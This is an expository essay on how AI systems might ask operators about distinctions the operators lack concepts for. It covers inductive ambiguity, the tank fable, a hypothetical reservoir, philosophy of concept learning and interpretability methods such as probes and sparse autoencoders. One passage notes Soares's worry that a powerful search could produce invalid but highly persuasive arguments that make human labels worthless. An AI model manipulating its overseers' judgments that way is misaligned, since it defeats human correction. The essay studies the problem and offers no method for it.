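# Communicating machine-discovered distinctions to operators who lack the concepts

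## When a system must ask about a difference its operator cannot name

The operator, the person who sets a machine-learning system's task, often teaches the system by marking example cases as right or wrong. A training procedure then fits a rule that reproduces those marks, but usually many rules could. An inductive ambiguity arises when two or more plausible rules fit every example but disagree on new cases, so the examples cannot show which rule the operator had in mind. An obvious remedy is for the system to ask the operator a question, called a query, before it acts.

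Queries work well enough when the operator understands them. Someone who has taught a garden robot to pull weeds can say whether clover counts as a weed. But a trained system can also sort its inputs by a feature that no person has noticed, and two candidate rules may differ only in how they treat that feature. The operator then lacks the concept (the ability to apply the distinction to new cases and reason with it). The system has no word for the feature to use in its question, and it is unclear what would count as an answer. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, first wrote about ambiguity with much easier cases in mind.

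### The tank fable and the case for asking

The usual illustration is a story about tanks, which Soares (2015) tells in *The Value Learning Problem*. Someone photographs empty woods one day, and woods with tanks hidden among the trees the next. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart and does very well even on pictures held back from training, but it does badly on new pictures. The first day was sunny and the second cloudy, and the classifier had learned to detect brightness.

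The story is a fable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects printed versions dating back to 1992. None has a primary source, and they differ on the decade, the army, the kind of tank and the telltale feature. One person remembers hearing it in 1984 about pigeons. The most likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s on detecting tanks in photographs, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Soares takes the story from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, whose version reverses the weather. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, has a better-sourced anecdote in a footnote. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich told them that his laboratory had once prepared microscope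 slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier sorted the bugs with remarkable accuracy by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day. Presumably nobody in the laboratory had thought of bubble size as part of the data.

Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the theory of alignment, and both use the fable to illustrate a larger danger. Soares considers a powerful system that learns from labelled examples which outcomes people value. Suppose the examples rate happy people highly and suffering people poorly. A simple generalisation is that human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are valuable, and a system that acts on this rule may build animatronic figures that do so. The programmers could easily have left such figures out of the data because it never occurred to them that the system would need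 to be told about them. Collecting examples more carefully doesn't fully solve this, since people can only cover the dimensions they think of. Soares concludes that a safe learner has to find plausibly relevant dimensions on which it has no data and ask its operators about them.

He also worries about which questions a system would ask first. It might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and only ask whether brains are necessary long after the programmers have lost interest. The programmers could answer any of these questions in a second if asked, because they have concepts of wind, elevation and brains.

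In Taylor and colleagues' version of the fable, the classifier must tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and the training pictures show all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A learner can keep a set of plausible hypotheses, all the rules that have fitted the data well so far. One might be that the user cares about the type of tank, and another that the user cares about brightness. In a framework called KWIK, for "knows what it knows", the learner classifies a picture only when all the remaining hypotheses agree about it. When they disagree significantly, it outputs the symbol ⊥ and a person supplies the label. The two hypotheses disagree about a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner outputs ⊥. The person labels the picture "American", which rules out the brightness hypothesis.

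KWIK algorithms are guaranteed to output ⊥ only a limited number of times, usually a polynomial in the dimension of the hypothesis space, and under certain conditions they make no critical errors. However, efficient algorithms exist only for simple classes of hypotheses, such as small finite sets, and the guarantee holds only if at least one hypothesis in the set is right. Taylor and colleagues give much less attention to the person who supplies the labels. Their closest remark concerns a related method in which the learner asks for counterexamples to a hypothesis. They write that, for complex systems, people may need more transparent hypothesis spaces to interact efficiently with the learner.

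### When a label is not an answer

*Identifying ambiguous inductions* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a page on the wiki Arbital, describes how this scheme can fail even though the person only has to label pictures. Brightness is a very simple rule, so a classifier would probably learn it first. Suppose the system then uses its queries to find the exact brightness at which the boundary lies. It shows the user random fields of pixels at intermediate levels of illumination. The user has no idea what is going on, sees no tanks in the noise, and labels every field "not tank". The system learns that only quite sunny levels of illumination count as "tank".

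All of those labels are correct. The system asked questions that were sensible given what it had learned, and the user answered honestly, but the answers refined a rule the user never had in mind. Yudkowsky argues that standard query methods locate the boundary of a concept, which is a different task from noticing that the examples might fit more than one concept.

The bright American tank worked much better than the grey pixel fields for two reasons. First, the two rules, A and B, classify the picture of the tank differently, and a label on a case *x* can decide between them only if A(*x*) ≠ B(*x*). Second, the user can label the picture using their own idea of an American tank, which is what they care about. They don't need to know that brightness was ever in doubt, or even have a word for it. Asking by example can therefore work even when the operator lacks the word. It becomes difficult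 when the operator's concepts don't apply, or aren't relevant, to the cases where A and B disagree.

*Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) recounts an experiment in which Baum and Lang (1992) tried to train a classifier of handwritten digits with a query algorithm that needed people to locate the boundary between two digits, such as a 5 and a 7. They expected that showing people in-between images one at a time and asking for labels would produce errors, so they let each person scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie at the edge of recognisability. The resulting classifier did worse than three algorithms that used no such queries, and worse than a crude baseline that put the boundary halfway between the two images. Baum and Lang suggested that finding the boundary was beyond human competence. Their subjects knew what a 5 and a 7 are, but that didn't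 equip them to answer a question about the images in between.

In theory, the same kind of query is very powerful. In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, Wang and Dughmi (2026) point to classes of rules, such as straight-line boundaries in two dimensions, for which a learner's error falls exponentially with the number of labels if it can make up its own questions, but only polynomially if it must choose them from an existing pool. They assume the realizable setting, in which some rule in the class agrees with every label. The answers from Baum and Lang's subjects did not meet that assumption.

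In a comment on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the difficulty seemed to him to lie in a system's motivation rather than its inductive capability. He wrote that a moderately sophisticated reasoner should be able to infer what was going on in the tank case, for instance by predicting what a human would say when shown two proposed classifications of a new image. His instinct was to try to build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when they ask for clarification.

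This seems right for tanks and brightness, and it has held up. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a taxonomy of the epistemic risks that arise when language models reduce ambiguous material to a single meaning, attributes part of the problem to training objectives that favour one confident interpretation and penalise hedging. Among other remedies, it proposes training models to recognise when a request has several readings and then to lay them out or ask. Much as Christiano did, this treats the failure as a matter of what training rewards.

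But his argument assumes that the human can say something informative about the two classifications. If the human has no concept of what separates them, the best prediction of the reply is "I don't know", or a label given for some unrelated reason. Even a system that was fully disposed to ask and predicted the reply perfectly would not learn which rule the operator wants. Current methods mostly make the same assumption. According to *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), systems that translate requests into code express the competing interpretations as different programs or first state them in ordinary language, and question-answering systems list the interpretations and let the user choose. These methods all require someone to be able to write the interpretations in a form the user can follow.

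### Distinctions as directions

Inside a neural network, a distinction is roughly a direction that separates one group of inputs from another, and a system could use it even if nobody can write it down. For each input, the network computes long lists of numbers on the way to its output. These numbers are the input's activations, also called its latent representation. A toy network might have only two of them, and four inputs might have the activations (3, 1), (6, 5), (1, 3) and (5, 6). To score each input along the direction (1, −1), we take the inner product, which means multiplying the first number by 1 and the second by −1, then adding the results. The scores are 2, 1, −2 and −1, so the direction separates the first two inputs from the last two, with zero as the dividing line. Neither number separates them alone. Sorted by either one, the inputs run 1, 3, 5, 6 with the two groups alternating,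 so a person who inspected one number at a time would miss the distinction.

A concept vector is a direction that represents one concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) presented a way to derive one from a concept people already have, such as stripes, by collecting examples of it and finding the direction that distinguishes their activations. A system that needs to ask about a distinction of its own has to start with the vector and find something a human can grasp, without human-chosen examples to show what the vector means.

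The approach also assumes that networks encode concepts as straight directions. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and accept that they may miss concepts with a more tangled representation. They write M for what a machine knows and H for what humans know, so M − H is what only the machine knows. M − H includes machine-only distinctions, which a system uses but no person yet has as concepts. Schut and colleagues study whether grandmasters could learn such things from the chess program AlphaZero.

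### A reservoir with two meanings of "clean"

In a hypothetical case, a water company puts an AI system in charge of a reservoir and tells it to keep the water "clean". Instruments take forty chemical readings from every sample, and the operator has marked 200 samples as clean or not clean. Two rules reproduce all 200 marks. Rule A calls a sample clean when a few familiar contaminants are low. Rule B calls it clean when a pattern across all forty readings is absent. In the 200 samples, the pattern appeared exactly when the contaminants were high. The rules disagree on 8 per cent of new samples, where the contaminants are low but the pattern is present.

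The pattern has no name, and no chemist has ever described this combination of readings. Each reading looks ordinary on its own, as the numbers did in the toy network. The system has a concept vector for the pattern, so it can score any sample and easily pick out the disputed ones, but it cannot finish the question "By *clean*, did you also mean free of ...?"

It is also unclear from the numbers whether the pattern matters. If two rules picked in advance truly disagree on 8 per cent of samples, the chance that they agree on 200 samples in a row is 0.92²⁰⁰, or about one in 17 million. So either the water has changed since the operator did the labelling, or training searched an enormous number of patterns and kept one that happened to fit. The second explanation is quite possible with forty readings to combine, and the pattern may then be an accident of the data. If the water has changed, the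 pattern may be an early trace of something the operator would hate to find in the reservoir.

Existing work handles the detection half of the problem fairly well. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) defines ambiguity in nearly the same way as the example: a case is ambiguous when several models that predict about equally well, known as a Rashomon set, disagree about it or about close neighbours of it. The paper proposes flagging such cases for human review. Applied to the reservoir, such a method would send the disputed samples to the operator.

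The operator would then look at the contaminants, find them low, and write "clean". This would appear to settle the matter in favour of rule A, but the operator checked only the readings they understand, and would have written the same word whether the pattern was harmless or the first sign of a disaster. The user with the grey pixel fields had the same problem, except that in the tank story someone could have told them the difference was "brightness".

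### An argument that such queries have no answer

The worries above might suggest that the operator cannot answer the system's question. No single source makes the full case for this, but we can reconstruct it from those worries as an argument with five premises.

1. Some inductive ambiguities turn on machine-only distinctions.
2. Nobody can give the operator the concept.
3. An operator without the concept cannot check an explanation of it.
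4. No route to an answer avoids the concept.
5. Even with the concept, the operator may have no preference to report.

The first premise is an empirical claim, and it could be false in two ways. Every pattern that a network uses might turn out to be something people already have a name for, or a combination of such things. The reservoir would then be purely hypothetical, and the ordinary methods of clarification would be enough. Or machine-only distinctions might exist but never matter to what anyone wants. The premise therefore requires a distinction that is new to people and on which two readings of a task differ.

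The words "nobody can" make Premise 2 a strong claim, and one operator who learned one such concept would refute it. A weaker version would still hold, that some concepts are hard to teach or take longer to teach than the operator has to decide. That may be bad enough in practice, since a concept that takes a year to learn is little help to a reservoir operator who has a week to decide.

Suppose the teaching fails, and the system instead describes the pattern as "a kind of early souring". The operator knows what souring is and can answer a question about it, but can't check whether the description fits the pattern, because they have only the description. Soares raises a version of this difficulty about moral arguments. A powerful search for persuasive arguments may find some that are invalid but extremely persuasive, and if people label such an argument valid after seeing it, their label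 is worthless. An explanation has the same weakness if operators can test it only by whether they find it satisfying. Researchers study a closely related problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it represents as true.

Read strictly, premise 4 includes premise 3, since an operator who trusts an explanation is already answering without the concept. The two are still worth separating because the evidence for and against each is of a different kind. Premise 4 is best taken to cover the routes that need neither the concept nor an explanation of it. For example, the operator might be asked only about consequences they understand, such as whether fish die, or might tell the system to avoid disputed cases. The premise is that every such route either fails or requires the concept after all.

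The fifth premise may fail even if all the teaching succeeds and the operator can spot the pattern in a table of readings as easily as they can smell chlorine. They may find that they don't care about it either way, or that they have never had a view and must now make one up. Soares discusses goals for which the operators themselves do not know what they intend, and he notes that any query a system makes will affect the operator in some way. A lesson in a new concept is a very long query, and it may create the preference that the operator then reports. It would be odd to treat that preference as a report of what they meant by "clean" when they marked the 200 samples. In the KWIK framework, this means the hypothesis set may not contain the right hypothesis because none exists.

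Premises 1 to 4 work only together. Premise 1 supplies the cases. An operator could then answer by acquiring the concept, by relying on an explanation of it, or by some way around both, and premises 2, 3 and 4 rule these out in turn. If any of those three premises is false for a given query, that query may have an answer. Premise 5 is independent of the others. If the operator has no preference, the query has no true answer, however well they understand it. But the premise is only that the operator "may" have no preference, so it rules out an answer only for queries where they have none, and it leaves open how many such queries there are.

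## What it is to lack a concept

Premises 2, 3 and 4 all concern an operator who lacks the concept, but people can lack a concept in different ways. An operator may only be missing a word, and so need a slightly longer question, or may have a mind that could never hold the concept, in which case no lesson will help. How plausible premise 2 is depends heavily on where the operator falls between these extremes.

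### Five conditions

In the mildest case, a person recognises a distinction but has no word for it. English has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, as German does with *übermorgen*, but English speakers make plans for that day without trouble. A system can communicate such a distinction by describing it or pointing to examples. The reservoir operator would be in this position if years at the plant had taught them to recognise samples with the pattern but they had never named them. That seems unlikely when every reading looks ordinary, but it is easy to check by showing the operator a few samples with the pattern and a few without.

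A person may also know all the parts of a concept without having put them together. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, describe a student of Scottish country dancing who missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a sequence of eight moves. She knows how to cast off and lead down the set, but she has to watch her classmates several times and correct her version before she has the whole dance in mind. A system can ask about such a combination using only words the operator understands. If the reservoir pattern were three readings rising together, the system could explain it in one sentence. If it were a weighted sum of all forty readings, the system could still state it in full, but the operator could understand every term and be unable to use the result. The order of the lesson might matter too. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) presents a computational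 model of learners who store earlier insights and build later ones from them. The model predicts that the same evidence in a different order leads to systematically different concepts.

Some differences are beyond a person's senses. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, describes an approximate sense of number that people share with rats and pigeons. It compares quantities by their ratio, so a person who only glanced at two cards, one with 10 dots and one with 11, would have to guess which had more. Counting the dots solves the problem. Other differences are visible but go unnoticed. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in the symposium transcript *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, record the psychologist Jean Mandler's admission that she was over fifty before she realised that people's eyes are level with their ears. Mandler only had to look,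 but the person comparing dots needs a procedure or an instrument. The reservoir operator needs one too, and the system could provide it by showing a red light whenever the pattern is present. The operator could then separate the samples perfectly without knowing what the light meant.

Arbital's page *Strong uncontainability* gives an example of a missing theory. Someone from the tenth century wonders how people a thousand years later might cool their houses. They understand the problem and can think of solutions, such as diverting a stream through the living room. But if they saw the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect the machine to work until someone told them how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. A description can therefore be complete and correct and still leave its reader unable to judge it. The tenth-century reader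 needs to learn the physics first, and an operator facing a query of this kind likewise needs a lesson before answering it.

The reservoir case is probably best described as a missing theory. The pattern could be a trace of some process in the water that chemists have not described, and an operator who learned to spot it would still not know why it matters. In one respect the operator is worse off than the medieval reader, because the engineer who explains the air conditioner knows the physics. The water company's system may detect the pattern without any account of what produces it, in which case nobody can explain it to the operator yet.

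Finally, there may be concepts that no human mind could hold. Nobody can give a human example, since anyone who understood it would refute it, so the Arbital page uses a chimpanzee faced with an air conditioner. If the reservoir pattern were like this, the system would have to look for an answer that doesn't need the concept. But the operator would have much the same experience if they lacked a theory that nobody had yet worked out. The lessons would fail in both cases, so their failure would not show which case it was.

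### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

There is a well-known argument that even quite ordinary concepts cannot be learned. The philosopher Jerry Fodor published it in 1975, in *The Language of Thought*, and restated it at the symposium where Mandler spoke. It has three premises:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about which things fall under it and test that hypothesis against experience.
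2. A learner has to state the hypothesis in concepts they already have. A basic concept, one with no simpler concepts as parts, would have to appear in the very hypothesis by which someone was supposed to learn it, so nobody learns basic concepts.
3. Most everyday concepts are basic.

It follows that people do not learn most of their concepts. Suppose the system shows the reservoir operator fifty marked samples that have the pattern and fifty unmarked samples that don't. The operator tries out hypotheses, such as that the marked samples are high in nitrate or come from the north shore. The correct hypothesis is that they have the pattern, but it seems that only someone who can already think about the pattern could try that one. *Fodor on concepts* (2013) makes the general point that a theory of inductive learning explains how a learner should move around a space of hypotheses as evidence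 comes in, but assumes the space is already given. On Fodor's account, the operator is like a KWIK learner whose set of hypotheses lacks the right one.

Most critics attacked the third premise, and Fodor eventually decided he didn't need it. If a bachelor is an unmarried man, someone learning the concept of a bachelor must test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men. This requires thinking about the property of being an unmarried man, and anyone who can do that, Fodor argued, already has the concept. By this reasoning, nobody learns any concept, whether basic or complex.

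Margolis and Laurence use the dancer as a counterexample to the stronger version. Near the end, she has the whole sequence except for one move. She watches again, sees that the dancers cast up before the final turn, and is sure at once that this was the only thing missing. Only then does she assemble the complete sequence in her mind. All the testing takes place before she has the concept, so the process is not circular. The example works well for combinations the learner hasn't yet formed, but it doesn't help with concepts that have no familiar parts.

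*Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* (Deigan, 2021) argues that someone can consider a hypothesis without having had the ability to think it, which Fodor assumes is impossible. In the same way, a student can draw the ball numbered 58 from a bag of 10,000 by luck, without having the ability to draw that ball. This gap in Fodor's argument might matter for basic concepts as well. Some cognitive scientists think that people generate hypotheses partly by random sampling. If so, a learner could stumble on a hypothesis before having the concept, and acquire the concept as the evidence comes in. This is unlikely to work for a pattern across forty readings, because there are so many wrong hypotheses to stumble on first.

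Even if Fodor was right, premise 2 of the argument about queries would not follow. He said that concepts nobody learns need not be innate, and that experience might produce them by some process other than testing hypotheses, as when a young bird imprints on its mother. Fodor was interested in whether such a process counts as learning, but the answer makes no difference to the water company. If looking at a hundred samples somehow triggers the concept in the operator, the operator has it and can answer.

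### Carey's reply

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey agrees with Fodor that most everyday concepts are basic, but she denies his other two premises. One of her counterexamples is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. A nestling learns which way is north by storing the arrangement of stars around the point the night sky turns around. In planetarium experiments, researchers made the sky turn around an arbitrary point, and the birds later navigated by that point. The birds did not choose between hypotheses at any stage. Carey accepts that their representation of north is closer to perception than to thought, but she argues that people form some genuine concepts almost as easily. A single encounter with a kangaroo can give someone the concept of that kind of animal without their building it from a definition.

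Definitions often don't break a concept down into simpler ones. A chemist might define gold as the element with atomic number 79, but Carey (2011) points out in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* that no one is born with the concepts *element* and *atomic number*. She argues that some new concepts belong to systems that are incommensurable with the old ones. She takes the term "incommensurable" from the history of science, where Thomas Kuhn applied it to rival theories.

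Her main example is number. Besides having the approximate sense of number that confuses 10 with 11, infants can keep track of up to three separate objects, though they have no symbol for how many there are. Toddlers also learn the grammar of words such as *a* and *some*. None of this lets a child think of exactly seven things. Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite the number words and point at objects one by one when someone asks "how many?", but the words mean no more to them than the letters of the alphabet would. If someone asks them for a set of five, they can't produce it.

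Children take another year and a half to two years to work out how counting represents number. They learn what *one* means, then *two* about seven to nine months later, then *three* and *four*, matching each word to a small set they can hold in memory. Eventually they notice that when they count three things, they always finish on the word they already use for three. This prompts them to match the order of words in the list to the order of sets that grow by one thing at a time. They conclude that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before it, which gives *five*, *six* and *seven* their meanings. Carey calls this Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The learner first memorises a set of words that have fixed relations to each other but no meanings yet, then fills in the meanings by analogy with things they already understand.

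De Benedetto and Poth (2024) report in *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization* that Fodor answered that bootstrapping is still circular. If the child reaches the new concept by rational inference, the child must form hypotheses that already contain it. Rips (2006) similarly objects that bootstrapping number concepts works only if the child somehow restricts "next number" to fit the structure of the natural numbers, and a child who can do that doesn't need bootstrapping. The philosopher Georges Rey, in *Innate and Learned* (2014), allows that bootstrapping may be how children come to use number concepts, but he thinks it presupposes the expressive power that Carey says it creates.

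Carey replied that Rey's sense of possessing a concept is empty. If a person possesses every concept they could end up using after some process of development, then everyone is born possessing *quark* and *democracy* in that sense, and nobody would dispute it. She asks instead which concepts a child can use now. She concedes that a child with sufficiently rich logical resources could in principle construct the meanings of the number words by combination. A computer model by Piantadosi and colleagues did so after considering more than 11,000 hypotheses. She doubts that children have those resources or learn this way. De Benedetto and Poth side with Carey overall, but they think earlier defences of bootstrapping left out the decisive step, in which a learner gives an empty symbol a new meaning.

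The dispute is still open, but little of it affects the operator, who needs to be able to use the concept. Both sides accept that two-year-olds cannot use the concept *seven* and that most four-year-olds can. How children learn number is therefore good evidence against the strong form of premise 2, since teaching and practice do enable people to use a concept they lacked. It also supports the weaker form, because the children needed well over a year with the words in daily use, surrounded by adults who already had the concept.

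### Are some concepts closed to people?

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that some concepts are beyond a mind's reach, however much it practices. He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. The property may still be real, as electrons are, though no monkey will ever have the concept of one. McGinn saw no reason to think that humans are the first animals without such limits. He proposed that we are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness, because introspection reveals only consciousness, perception reveals only the brain, and neither leads to a concept of the link.

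The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". Any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks minds that create explanations are similar. He argues that another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, both of which we can extend with technology. He considers the claim that something in nature is entirely beyond human explanation no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

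A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. The Arbital page sets aside as trivial the sense in which people could "understand" anything by simulating another mind with external storage and simple rules. A patient clerk could work through the water system's arithmetic with pencil and paper and give its verdict on every sample, but would know no more about the pattern than the operator watching the red light. The universality of computers guarantees only that the clerk could do the arithmetic. Deutsch needs the further claim that people can always turn such a computation into an explanation, and the analogy with computers does not establish that. People have acquired many concepts that their ancestors lacked, but this history cannot settle the question, because a concept that nobody could ever hold would leave no trace in it. McGinn's comparison with other animals makes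 closure credible in general, but it gives no way to tell whether a particular pattern in a reservoir is closed to us. Someone defending the strong form of premise 2 for a given query would need to show that the pattern in question is closed to us.

Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand given as much time and help as they need. Even if it is true, it doesn't refute the weaker form of premise 2, because this operator may still be unable to learn the concept before the decision is due. Carey stresses that some concepts are much harder to learn than others. People pick up some on first hearing a word in context, while others require years of concentrated study, and many people never acquire them despite years of teaching at school. Replacing the operator with someone who learns faster would not fully solve the problem. A hydrologist might master the pattern in time, but could then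 only report what the hydrologist wants or guess what the operator would want.

### How to tell whether someone has the concept

If a lesson has a deadline, someone needs a way to judge whether it has worked. Schut and colleagues needed one for their chess study, and defined a concept as a unit of knowledge. They call it knowledge because it helps to solve some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to identify birds. In practice, they count something as a concept if one agent can transfer it to another and the second agent then does better at the task. The definition doesn't mention words, so it applies equally to a machine and a grandmaster. The medieval reader's blueprint would not count as a concept, at least until the lesson on pressure, because the blueprint alone would not help the reader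 decide how to cool a house.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a way to measure whether a person has learned a concept from a machine. They represent the concept as a function that assigns a value to each input, such as whether a language model would judge a given answer to be good. In their simulatability test, the person predicts the values for new inputs after the lesson, and the examiner compares these predictions with the values the machine computes. For example, someone who has learned from the model that it rates flowery language highly should be able to predict which new answers will get high ratings. The test suits the reservoir because the examiner can use the system's own score as the answer key and doesn't need to have the concept.

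Whether a test can show that an operator has the concept depends heavily on the choice of samples. An operator who has never heard of the pattern and judges only by the familiar contaminants will still agree with rule B on 92 per cent of new samples. Testing on the disputed samples alone would be no better, since rule B calls all of them "not clean" and the operator could get full marks by always giving that answer. A fairer test would use only samples with low contaminants, half with the pattern and half without, so that someone who knew nothing about the pattern would score about 50 per cent.

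An operator can pass even this test by using a shortcut. Suppose the pattern tends to appear after heavy rain, when the water is also slightly cloudy. Without quite realising it, the operator learns to look for cloudiness and gets 95 per cent of the new samples right. They pass without having learned to recognise the pattern, much as the classifier in the tank story learned to recognise the weather. If they then say they don't mind the pattern, they mean that they don't mind cloudy water. An examiner could add clear samples that have the pattern, but only if they had thought of cloudiness, and there may be other shortcuts nobody has thought of.

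Fodor complained at the symposium that psychologists equate having a concept with being able to sort things, when sorting is only one sign of having it. He added that people can think about things they cannot sort. For example, someone can dread carbon monoxide without being able to detect it. They would fail a simulatability test on samples of air, but could still say that they want no carbon monoxide in the house. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an operator has nothing useful to say.

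A better test would also check whether the operator can reason with the concept, as Carey's studies do with number. Two-year-olds who can recite numbers and point to objects seem to understand counting until someone asks how many there would be if one more were added. For the reservoir, the examiner could give the operator a cloudy sample that has the pattern and ask what would remove the pattern. An operator who had been judging by cloudiness would suggest filtering out the mud, and the system's score for the filtered water could then show that the pattern was still there.

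## Finding distinctions inside a machine, and whether they are new to people

An examiner can use the reservoir system's own score as an answer key only if someone has located the pattern inside the system. Networks don't come with a list of the distinctions they use, so researchers have to search for them. Their findings are also the main evidence on premise 1, that some inductive ambiguities depend on machine-only distinctions. Researchers have become fairly good at finding distinctions, but checking that one is new to people is much harder.

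### Searching for concepts people already have

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* uses its concept vectors to test what a classifier relies on, for example whether it uses stripes to recognise zebras. The vector *v* for stripes is perpendicular to a flat boundary between the activations of striped pictures and those of random ones, and it points to the striped side. A researcher then works out how the network's zebra output would change if the activations of a zebra picture *x* moved slightly in the direction of *v*. If *f*(*x*) stands for the activations and *h* for the function that turns them into the zebra output, the rate of change is

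∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

If this is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, stripes get a value of 0.9 for zebras. The researcher repeats the procedure with other random pictures to check that an arbitrary direction wouldn't do as well. The method is called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors".

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) found that concept-based explanations of the same network could change considerably when the examples came from a different dataset. The method can't be applied to the reservoir at all, because nobody can collect samples that have the pattern without using the system to identify them.

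McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used a related method to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. The program had learned by playing against itself and had never seen a human game, so nothing in its training pushed it towards people's ideas. They wrote each concept as a function *c* that gives a number for every position. For example, "has both bishops" is 1 or 0. They took some of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written human ideas such as king safety into it, and wrote 116 more themselves. For each concept and each layer of the network, they then fitted a linear probe, which estimates the concept's value from a weighted sum of the activations *z*:

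*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*

Fitting means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* to keep the squared error (*g*(*z*) − *c*)² small over as many as 100,000 positions. A penalty λ|*w*|, added to the error, discourages large weights. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers compressed the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The fitted weights *w* are a concept vector.

The probes predicted many of the concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. For most concepts, they did poorly when given the raw board or an untrained network's activations, so training had made the information accessible. McGrath and colleagues also estimated AlphaZero's value for each piece, and these values settled close to those chess players commonly accept.

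This counts against premise 1. If a program that never played a human still came to represent mobility and king safety, people may already have found most of the useful distinctions in chess. But a probe can only find concepts that a researcher thought to look for. Accuracy for most concepts also stopped rising about halfway through the network's twenty blocks, which suggests that the later blocks were choosing moves or computing something outside the list. The match between AlphaZero's activations and Stockfish's assessment of threats improved early in training but declined as the program became stronger still. Schut and colleagues later used convex optimization and a comparison of AlphaZero's games with human ones to search for concepts that such a list leaves out.

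### Finding distinctions without labels

A researcher without examples can look for structure in the activations themselves. The simplest way is to group inputs whose activations lie close together, but this can easily miss a distinction. In the toy network described earlier, the distinction separated the inputs with activations (3, 1) and (6, 5) from those with activations (1, 3) and (5, 6). Because (6, 5) is closest to (5, 6), and (3, 1) is closest to (1, 3), grouping by closeness pairs every input with one from the other side. It sorts the inputs by the overall size of their activations instead.

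Non-negative matrix factorization looks for a few basic patterns that add up to all the observed activations. The researcher puts the activations in a table *V*, with one row per input, and searches for two tables without negative entries, *W* and *H*, such that

*V* ≈ *WH*

Each row of *H* is a basic pattern, and each row of *W* lists how much of every pattern an input contains. In the toy network, the patterns (3, 1) and (1, 3) are enough to rebuild every input. The input (6, 5), for example, is 1.625 times (3, 1) plus 1.125 times (1, 3). The first two inputs contain more of (3, 1) and the last two more of (1, 3), so the distinction appears without any labels. But the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild the inputs just as exactly, and they are only the two original numbers, neither of which separates the groups. The factorization gives no reason to prefer the useful pair. McGrath and colleagues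 applied this method to AlphaZero and recognised several of the patterns, but they could not explain most of those from the later layers.

A sparse autoencoder does have a reason to prefer one set of patterns to another. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations *x* of a larger one. An encoder turns *x* into a list of features *z*, and a decoder uses *z* to produce a reconstruction *x̂*. Training keeps the following sum small:

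‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the sizes of all the features, and the number λ sets how heavily that total counts. This penalty drives most features to zero, so only a few are active for any one input. In the toy network, the penalty is lower for the useful pair of patterns. To compare the pairs, we scale every pattern to length one, so that longer patterns can't lower the penalty. The features needed to rebuild the four inputs then add up to about 23.7 with (3, 1) and (1, 3), and to 30 with (1, 0) and (0, 1).

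Autoencoders trained on a layer of a language model often have more features than the layer has activations, on the idea that a large body of text contains many concepts but a single sentence contains only a few. One feature responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish, and another to words that end in "it". *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) uses autoencoders on a chess network because they don't need labelled concepts.

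Researchers disagree about how useful these features are. In one evaluation of 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used them did no better than classifiers that used the language model's activations directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of this work after results like these. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the disappointing results come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance, and that autoencoders are much better suited to discovering concepts the researcher did not think of. They point to earlier work by Movva and colleagues on what makes people click on news headlines, which trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. This method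 produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and human raters found them more helpful.

This is good evidence that autoencoders can find things a researcher didn't expect, but it bears little on premise 1. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand. Someone may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click. If an autoencoder turns up "surprise", an operator could answer a question about it at once.

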